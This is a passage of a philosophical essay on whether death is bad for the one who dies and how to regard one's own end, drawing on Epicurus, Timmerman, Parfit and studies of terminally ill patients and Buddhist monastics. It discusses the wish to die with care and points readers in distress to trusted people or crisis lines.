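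Only the first of these is just a change in how he describes his life. A hedonist should welcome the second if the man really enjoys the conversations, and a desire theorist should welcome it if he really wants them. An objective list theorist can agree with Benatar that losing the ability to move is a loss. Nagel's example of a contented patient with a brain injury shows that adapting to a loss doesn't always make up for it. But unlike that patient, people with locked-in syndrome can usually understand what they have lost.

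The rung people choose on the ladder may depend on how they compare themselves with their neighbours. This is less of a problem for experience sampling, because people can enjoy something without making that comparison. The scale in the locked-in survey also reduces the problem by asking patients to compare their lives with their own past. If they remember that past as better than it was, as some paraplegic patients seem to, they will rate the present too low.

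One of Philo's replies in the *Dialogues* counts against Benatar's argument about optimism. An imagined opponent says that people complain only because they have a discontented temper, and Philo asks what could be a surer foundation for misery. By the same reasoning, a cheerful temper is a good foundation for happiness, even if it leads people to overrate the rest of their lives. Optimism can still hide suffering that people have forgotten. But Benatar needs it to hide so much that most lives that seem good are really bad, and evidence that people are biased isn't enough to show that the bias is that large.

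### How the will to live changes

Biases other than optimism also affect people's judgements of their lives. Some of the best evidence about how these judgements change comes from patients who are close to death. Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999), in *Will to live in the terminally ill*, asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. The ratings were stable most of the time, with a typical change of under 10 millimetres. But each patient's largest change within twelve hours averaged 33.1 millimetres, and the largest over thirty days averaged 68.0. The main predictors of the ratings were depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and the patient's sense of well-being.

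Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, followed 107 palliative patients in Portugal and Spain for thirty days. The will to live stayed high in 54 per cent of them, moderate in 17 per cent and low in 4 per cent. It declined in 22 per cent and grew in 3 per cent. So a weak will to live doesn't always recover in people who are dying, but very few of these patients had a low will to live throughout, even with a fatal illness. Their specialist care may have helped.

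People can also want to live and want to die at the same time. *I live my own life* studied 119 nursing home residents, with an average age of 88, and found that 11 had moderate to high scores for both. Asking these 11 only about the wish to die would have missed that they also wanted to live.

Whether people want to go on living often depends on things that others can change. In a study of 189 patients with end-stage cancer, described in The Hospitalist's *Sense of Dignity Drives Will to Live Among Terminally Ill Patients*, Chochinov and his colleagues linked the will to live with hopelessness, a sense of dignity and the feeling of being a burden. Patients may feel like a burden to people who don't see them that way.

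### Why a present wish to cease is weak evidence

In *Depressive symptoms are associated with unrealistic negative predictions of future life events*, Strunk, Lopez and DeRubeis (2006) asked people to predict events in their own lives and later checked whether they happened. People with many symptoms of depression were too pessimistic, while those with few symptoms were too optimistic. Benatar's charge of optimism therefore fits only the people with few symptoms.

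How well people predict their future matters on the deprivation account because the value of a death depends on the years it would prevent. Suppose a woman will have a year of severe depression worth −10 to her, then thirty years worth 4 each. Her future is worth −10 + 120 = 110. If she assumes during the bad year that every later year will be like it, she will value her future at −310. That is 420 too low, even if she is completely right about how bad she feels during that year.

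Depression can cause both a person's wish to die and their belief that nothing good is coming, so the two may not support each other. It can also cause this wish in people whose later years would be good, so a person can infer very little from the wish about what their own later years would be like. Anyone who feels this way now should tell someone they trust, or call a doctor or a crisis line, and let other people help them get through it.

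Long-term studies also suggest that a person who wants to die during a crisis will not usually go on wanting to. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002), in *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm*, reviewed research on people treated in hospital after harming themselves, not all of whom had wanted to die. Between 0.5 and 2 per cent died by suicide within a year, and more than 5 per cent after nine years. The great majority did not die this way, although surviving doesn't prove that they were glad to be alive. The suicide rate was still far higher than in the general population, which is a good reason for lasting support.

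People's judgments of their lives can change even in locked-in syndrome. Bruno and colleagues found that patients who had lived with it for longer were more likely to be happy, though this may be partly because unhappy patients died sooner. Rousseau and colleagues surveyed patients in 2007 and again in 2013. Of the 30 who rated their quality of life both times, 21 gave the same rating or a better one. One person who had wanted euthanasia in 2007 no longer did in 2013. But only 15 of the 23 patients who had wanted resuscitation still did.

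A settled judgement by someone who isn't depressed and knows their condition well is better evidence than a wish formed in a crisis. But it takes time to find out whether a judgement is settled. Bruno and colleagues say that well-being may take as long as a year to stabilise after locked-in syndrome begins, and they recommend telling new patients who want to die that they have a good chance of being happy again.

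## How a reasoning agent should regard its own end

Even someone who could predict exactly how good their remaining years would be must still decide what to do about death and how to feel about it. They can ask whether their end is bad for them, whether they have reason to avoid it, and what they should feel about it. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others, though people tend to assume it does. A driver can put on her seat belt every morning without feeling afraid, and a man can be sad on the last day of a good holiday even though he has every reason to go home.

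### Whether an Epicurean has reason to avoid death

If Epicurus was right that being dead is neither good nor bad for anyone, it's unclear why his followers should go to any trouble to stay alive. In 2019, Travis Timmerman turned this worry into a dilemma about self-regarding reasons, his term for reasons people have because of facts about their own well-being. He argues that on any believable view, people have such a reason to avoid death if avoiding it would increase their total well-being. Epicureans must either accept or deny this claim.

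Suppose that avoiding death gives Ruth, the botanist, no self-regarding reason to act, and that in 2020 a doctor had discovered the condition that was about to kill her painlessly and had offered to cure it with an injection that stings. The forty years she stood to gain had a total value of 370, so if the sting has a value of −1, the injection adds 369 to her life. But if avoiding death gives her no reason to accept, only the sting counts, and as far as her own good is concerned she should refuse. Similarly, if she could choose between two equally unpleasant treatments, one giving her an extra year and the other thirty, she would have no self-regarding reason to prefer the thirty.

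Epicureans will want to agree with deprivationists that the pleasures of those forty years give Ruth a reason to have the injection. The two sides then agree about how much good her life would contain with and without the injection, and about how strong a reason this gives her. They disagree only about whether to call her death "bad for her". Timmerman concludes that the dispute is merely verbal, like one between a botanist and a cook who know the same facts about tomatoes but disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit. He allows that the two sides might still disagree about which meaning of "bad for" is correct, but thinks that would be a different dispute.

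Timmerman's principle also applies in the other direction. If death would make someone's total well-being higher, they have some self-regarding reason not to avoid it. This claim is limited because it leaves out everyone else affected and depends on how the person's future would actually go, which nobody in despair can reliably foresee. Timmerman allows that someone with such a reason could still have most reason, all things considered, to avoid death.

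Frugé thinks that denying the deprivation account would undermine much more than our reasoning about death. If merely possible states of affairs can't be good or bad for a person, comparing two courses of action is pointless, since at least one of them will never happen. He argues that Epicureans must therefore accept either that our practical reasoning is hopelessly mistaken or that death can make us worse off. Since our practical reasoning seems at least mildly reliable, he concludes that death can.

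Epicurus couldn't easily accept that practical reasoning is hopeless, because he advised Menoeceus to pass up pleasures that lead to greater discomfort. That advice requires comparing what will happen with what would happen otherwise. An Epicurean could say instead that such comparisons make sense only between futures in which the person is alive. People could then still reason about most decisions about jobs and holidays, but not about decisions that involve a risk of death.

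Suppose a woman can drive home over an icy pass, with a one in a thousand chance of an instantly fatal crash, or take a safe road that takes an hour longer. The rest of her life would be worth 400 units of well-being to her, and the hour is worth 0.1. On the deprivation account, the risk is an expected loss of 400 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4, which is more than the hour is worth, so she should take the safe road. If she can't compare being alive with being dead, she has nothing to weigh against the lost hour. People make decisions like this all the time, usually without noticing, and an Epicurean needs to explain how to make them well.

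### How Epicureans can reply

One Epicurean reply is that caution has purposes besides avoiding death. Most crashes that could kill the driver could also leave her injured and in pain, and her friends would grieve if she died. This explains why an Epicurean would avoid the icy pass, but it doesn't explain Ruth's injection if we set other people aside, because the only pain in her case comes from the cure. Epicureans can say that the pleasures ahead are worth having, and Epicurus did think that a wise person would gladly live another good day, but if they say this, they accept Timmerman's principle.

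Epicureans could accept this cheerfully, because Epicurus wanted above all to free people from fear, and a person can act to avoid death without fearing it, as when she calmly takes an injection that will save her life. Mitsis's *Epicurus on Death and the Duration of Life* explains that Epicurus thought the fear of death is the main source of our unhappiness, whether we realise it or not, and that it drives people to compete for power, prestige and money in a desperate attempt to keep death away. If that is even partly true, losing the fear would be a great benefit whether or not death is bad.

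However, the benefits of losing a fear don't show that the fear is mistaken. Epicurus's argument was supposed to show that fear of death is mistaken by proving that there is nothing bad to be afraid of. If the dispute about badness is merely verbal, Epicureans need a new argument for staying calm. Some deprivationists would agree with them that fear is not a fitting response to death.

A different reply relies on the distinction between what is good for a person and what is good for that person's life. *Death as a fact of life* (Sušnik, 2020) illustrates it with a choice between two careers in architecture. One architect becomes famous for a bridge, but a week after his death it collapses because of a design flaw, and he is remembered as the most incompetent architect in his country. The other is unrecognised in his lifetime, but ten years after his death he becomes known as the most inventive.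 Sušnik believes most people would choose the second life, although they would never enjoy the fame, and suggests that people sometimes care more about their lives than about themselves.

This would give Ruth a reason to have the injection. Her life will be better if it is longer, and she can care about that even if her death wouldn't be bad for *her*. So an Epicurean could deny that she has a self-regarding reason to avoid death without telling her to refuse the injection. But the example of the architects is weaker than it looks, because the first architect designed a bridge that was going to fall down, possibly with people on it, and many of us would avoid that career even if nobody ever found out whose fault it was. The reply also makes Ruth's reason oddly impersonal. She would have the injection to improve her life as she might revise a chapter to improve her guide, whereas most people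 who take medicine think it is for their own good.

### Fear, disappointment and sadness

An emotion can fit its object even when it would be better not to feel it. Draper gives the example of a dangerous animal that is more likely to attack if it senses fear. The danger merits fear, but anyone facing the animal should try not to be afraid. Similarly, dread of death might spoil someone's life and still be fitting. Draper also distinguishes things worth avoiding, such as missing out on Aladdin's lamp, from things that merit distress. So even if we have good reason to avoid death, we still have to ask which feelings suit it.

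Fear seems an appropriate response to danger, and people can be in danger of losing something without being in danger of pain. A woman in the early stages of dementia may fear a time when she will no longer recognise her children. Her fear doesn't seem foolish, even if she knows that by then she won't understand what she has lost. If the deprivation account is right, a man waiting for a biopsy result can reasonably be afraid for the same kind of reason, because he may lose thirty good years.

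It's less clear that fear is a fitting response to the fact that everyone will die eventually, since that is a certainty rather than a danger and there may be nothing to do about it today. Many people also dread being dead as if it were an ordeal to get through. Epicurus was right that this is a mistake, and deprivationists should agree. Schopenhauer traced the fear of death to the will to live, but the origin of the fear doesn't settle whether it is reasonable.

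Draper ties disappointment to what a person could reasonably expect, but he considers other reactions too. It is also reasonable to resent being denied something you were entitled to, and to be dissatisfied if you are arbitrarily denied what most other people get. Resentment would suit someone dying because of a company's negligence, but it suits ordinary illness less well, since there is usually nobody to resent. Dissatisfaction suits a young person who is dying, because most people live much longer.

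None of these clearly fits death at ninety. But Draper thinks losing a benefit can merit disappointment even when the benefit was unlikely. A sweepstake finalist with a one in three chance of a million dollars could reasonably be very disappointed to lose. By the same standard, a man of ninety with a one in three chance of five more good years could be disappointed to learn he won't have them.

Sadness doesn't require any such expectation. The man on the last day of his holiday always knew he would go home, so he can't be disappointed, but he can still be sorry that it is over. This kind of sadness seems to fit the end of a good life at any age. A person can feel it and still be grateful for the life and fairly calm about its ending. Draper thinks equanimity is usually the right response to lacking a good, since each of us lacks countless goods. But equanimity isn't indifference, and a calm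 person can still go to some trouble to stay alive.

### Whether we should lament our deaths

In 2016, Timmerman argued that deprivationists can't accept what he calls the Nothing Bad, Nothing to Lament Assumption. This is the natural thought that people should lament their deaths if and only if those deaths are bad for them, and in proportion to how bad they are. On the deprivation account, how bad a death is depends on what would have happened otherwise, but how we should feel about it depends partly on what we could expect. Suppose a woman of 85 is about to die, the day before scientists discover a drug that would have given her another sixty happy years. On the deprivation account, her death is as bad as that of a healthy young woman. But nobody expected the drug, and it would be strange to say that she should be as upset as someone losing sixty years she was counting on.

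Timmerman proposed that each of us should have two attitudes to our own death. One should depend on when we can reasonably expect to die, so a woman of 85 could be fairly content while a woman of 30 with the same prognosis was devastated. The other should depend on how much good we reasonably believe death prevents, out of all the good that is metaphysically possible, even if the limits of human bodies rule it out. This second attitude could be something like sorrow that human lives are short when they might have been much longer.

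The first attitude is close to Draper's disappointment and seems right. The second is harder to assess. If the possible good has no limit, it isn't obvious how strong the attitude should be, and unlimited sorrow would be absurd. We also never had any prospect of living ten thousand years, much as we never had any prospect of finding Aladdin's lamp. But people sometimes mildly regret the human condition as a whole, even when they have no complaint about their own share, and Timmerman's proposal allows for this.

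Ishihara (2026), a doctoral student at Kyoto University, replied to Timmerman in a talk at the Australasian Association of Philosophy's conference in July. He argued that the deprivation account is compatible with the assumption about lamenting. He then tentatively defended a surprising consequence of accepting both, that in most actual cases we should not lament our deaths. We usually know very little about what our circumstances would be in the distant future if we didn't die, and so lack good enough reason to believe that our deaths are bad for us.

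This is a fair warning to anyone who is certain about what they will miss. But people can have reasonable expectations about the future without knowing how it would go. Suppose a healthy woman of thirty thinks her remaining decades have an 80 per cent chance of being worth 400 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth −200. On average, she can expect 320 − 40 = 280, and if she learned that she was dying, she could reasonably lament losing that. The next few years also count, and they are much easier to predict than the distant future. If ignorance did make lament inappropriate, it would make welcoming death inappropriate for the same reason.

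### If there is no deep self

Parfit held that a person's continued existence consists only in physical continuity and psychological connections. He denied the common belief in a deep, separate self that stays the same throughout life and that death destroys. Death breaks the direct connections between someone's present experiences and any future ones, but it leaves other connections in place, because people will remember her and some will act on her advice. Parfit found this comforting, because he thought death matters less once we see that it only breaks some connections.

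Parfit's view could relieve terror that comes from imagining an inner self about to fall into nothing, but it does less to address what death deprives us of. Ruth wanted to finish her guide, and she would have enjoyed the next 38 years. She loses those goods whether or not she has a deep self. If Parfit's argument showed that it doesn't matter that she will have no more experiences, it might equally show that it doesn't matter whether her experiences next year are pleasant or miserable, and hardly anyone wants to stop caring about that.

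Buddhist philosophers have long made a similar argument, and Buddhist monks and nuns study it for years. *Death and the Self* (Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, 2018) tested whether studying it makes them less afraid of death, using questionnaires given to Tibetan monastics, lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Indian Hindus, and Americans recruited online. One question asked people how similar they would be to their present selves after a week, a year and five years, from 0 (completely different) to 100 (exactly the same). Other questions measured fear of self-annihilation from 1 to 7, with items such as whether dying in a year's time was frightening because of "the loss and destruction of the self".

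The researchers also asked some participants to imagine that they had six months to live and owned the only dose of a medicine that would give them six more months. They could instead give it to a stranger with the same disease. Over ten questions, the time the stranger would gain rose from a month or less to more than five years.

| Group | Average similarity to future self | Average fear of self-annihilation | Kept the medicine every time |
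|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.04 | not asked |
| Bhutanese | 52.1 | 3.63 | not asked |
| Indian Hindus | 56.8 | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Non-religious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 3.33 | 31.2% |

The monastics denied most strongly that the self lasts, and 95 per cent of them said this doctrine reassured them about death. Yet they were by far the most afraid of self-annihilation and the least willing to give up the medicine. Nichols and colleagues also asked thirty Buddhist scholars how a good Buddhist ought to answer, and the scholars' average for fear of self-annihilation was only 2.23.

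The monastics' overall fear of death was similar to that of most other groups on the full questionnaire, which also covered fears about such things as unfinished plans, family and punishment after death. They believed in an afterlife at least as much as the other religious groups did. The samples were fairly large, with 300 monastics answering the questions about fear and 240 answering the one about the medicine.

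Nichols and colleagues suggest that the monastics still feel like lasting selves, even though they sincerely say otherwise. Remembering an experience makes it seem like one's own, and philosophical study may not remove this impression. Tibetan Buddhists distinguish a belief in the self that comes from doctrine, which argument can remove, from an innate one that only prolonged meditation can remove. None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the study doesn't show whether meditation would work. It also covered only one Buddhist tradition and doesn't establish what caused the difference. Years of thinking about the destruction of the self might make that prospect more vivid, or people already troubled by it might be more likely to enter a monastery.

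Parfit's claim was about how we *should* feel, so the monks' fear of death doesn't refute it. But he also hoped that accepting his view would change how people feel, and the study suggests that merely accepting an argument may not be enough. This also casts doubt on Epicurus's advice to Menoeceus to get used to the belief that death is nothing to us.

### Giving up the desires that death could thwart

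If death is bad because it thwarts people's desires, they might protect themselves by changing what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "thanatizing" one's desires. Someone who wants a project to succeed would instead want it to succeed if she is still alive. Voorhoeve's Epicurean sage has done something similar. If Ruth's desire had been to finish her guide if she lived, her death in 2020 would not have thwarted it.

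Luper objects that the strategy backfires, because death also prevents people from having and satisfying new desires. Even if Ruth had adjusted her desires, she would have formed and satisfied many new ones after 2020 had she lived, and her death would still deprive her of that. To be completely safe, she would have to make sure she never had any desires whose satisfaction would benefit her, but then she would already be missing everything she was afraid of losing.

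The Stanford entry gives a more moderate and useful version of the advice, which is to avoid goals that nobody could achieve in a normal lifetime, since they are bound to end in frustration. That is sensible for someone who wants to read every book ever written, but it seems too cautious about projects that people share. A forester can plant oaks that will take two centuries to mature, knowing that others will look after them, and her death won't thwart her desire that there be a forest.

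### One's own good and one's other aims

The forester's example also shows that people can want to stay alive for two different reasons. They may want the good things the future holds for them, or they may have an aim they can serve only by staying alive, like the father who wants to give his daughter a good start in life. Williams's categorical desires include both kinds.

A reason to stay alive for the sake of some other aim lasts only as long as staying alive serves that aim. A committee that raises money for a village hall is a clear example, because it has no well-being of its own. Its members have good reason to keep it going until they have built the hall, and none afterwards unless they find it something else to do. If they could get the hall sooner by handing over to a larger charity, they should dissolve the committee, and this would not be bad for the committee.

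People have a good of their own, so they are not like this. Suppose the father's daughter grows up and no longer needs him. He has lost one reason to go on living, but he can still enjoy his friends, his garden and his daughter's company. On the deprivation account, losing these would be bad for him even if nobody depended on him. Many aims can also be achieved only by the person who holds them, such as a mother's aim of bringing up her child herself.

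Someone who feels useless can easily confuse the two kinds of reason and conclude that there is no point in being alive because nobody needs them. That reasoning would work for the committee but not for a person. They may also be wrong that nobody needs them, and illness or exhaustion can make it very hard to see this or to imagine enjoying anything again. Anyone who is thinking this way about themselves should tell somebody they trust, a doctor or a crisis line today.

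Epicureans can have aims that outlast them too. Epicurus left a will that provided for his school, for the children of his dead friend Metrodorus, and for the yearly celebration of his own birthday. Cicero thought this was ridiculous from a man who taught that death is nothing to us. The birthday provision is a little hard to reconcile with that teaching, but providing for the children is consistent with it. Epicurus could want them to be safe for their own sake without thinking that their safety would benefit him. The same concern gave him a reason to stay alive while he could help them, even though he denied that his death would be bad for him.

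| Position | Fearing one's end | Avoiding it | Welcoming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Epicurean view | Groundless, though dying may hurt | Only to prevent pain or for the sake of other aims | No, because being dead benefits nobody |
| Bad for the life, not for the person (Sušnik) | Left open | Yes, to make one's life better | Never as a benefit to oneself |
| Deprivation account | Fits a danger of losing good years, while sadness fits their ending | Yes, more strongly the better the years ahead would be | Only if the future really would contain more bad than good, which a present wish to die can't establish |
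| Death also bad as annihilation (Benatar) | Regret fits every death | Yes, and sometimes even if the years ahead would be poor | At most as a lesser evil |
| Schopenhauer | No rational ground | Yes, in that suicide is a mistake and peace is possible only in life | Non-existence is preferable, but one should not seek death |
| No deep self (Parfit) | Less than most people feel | Yes, for the goods and plans ahead | Gives no new reason to |
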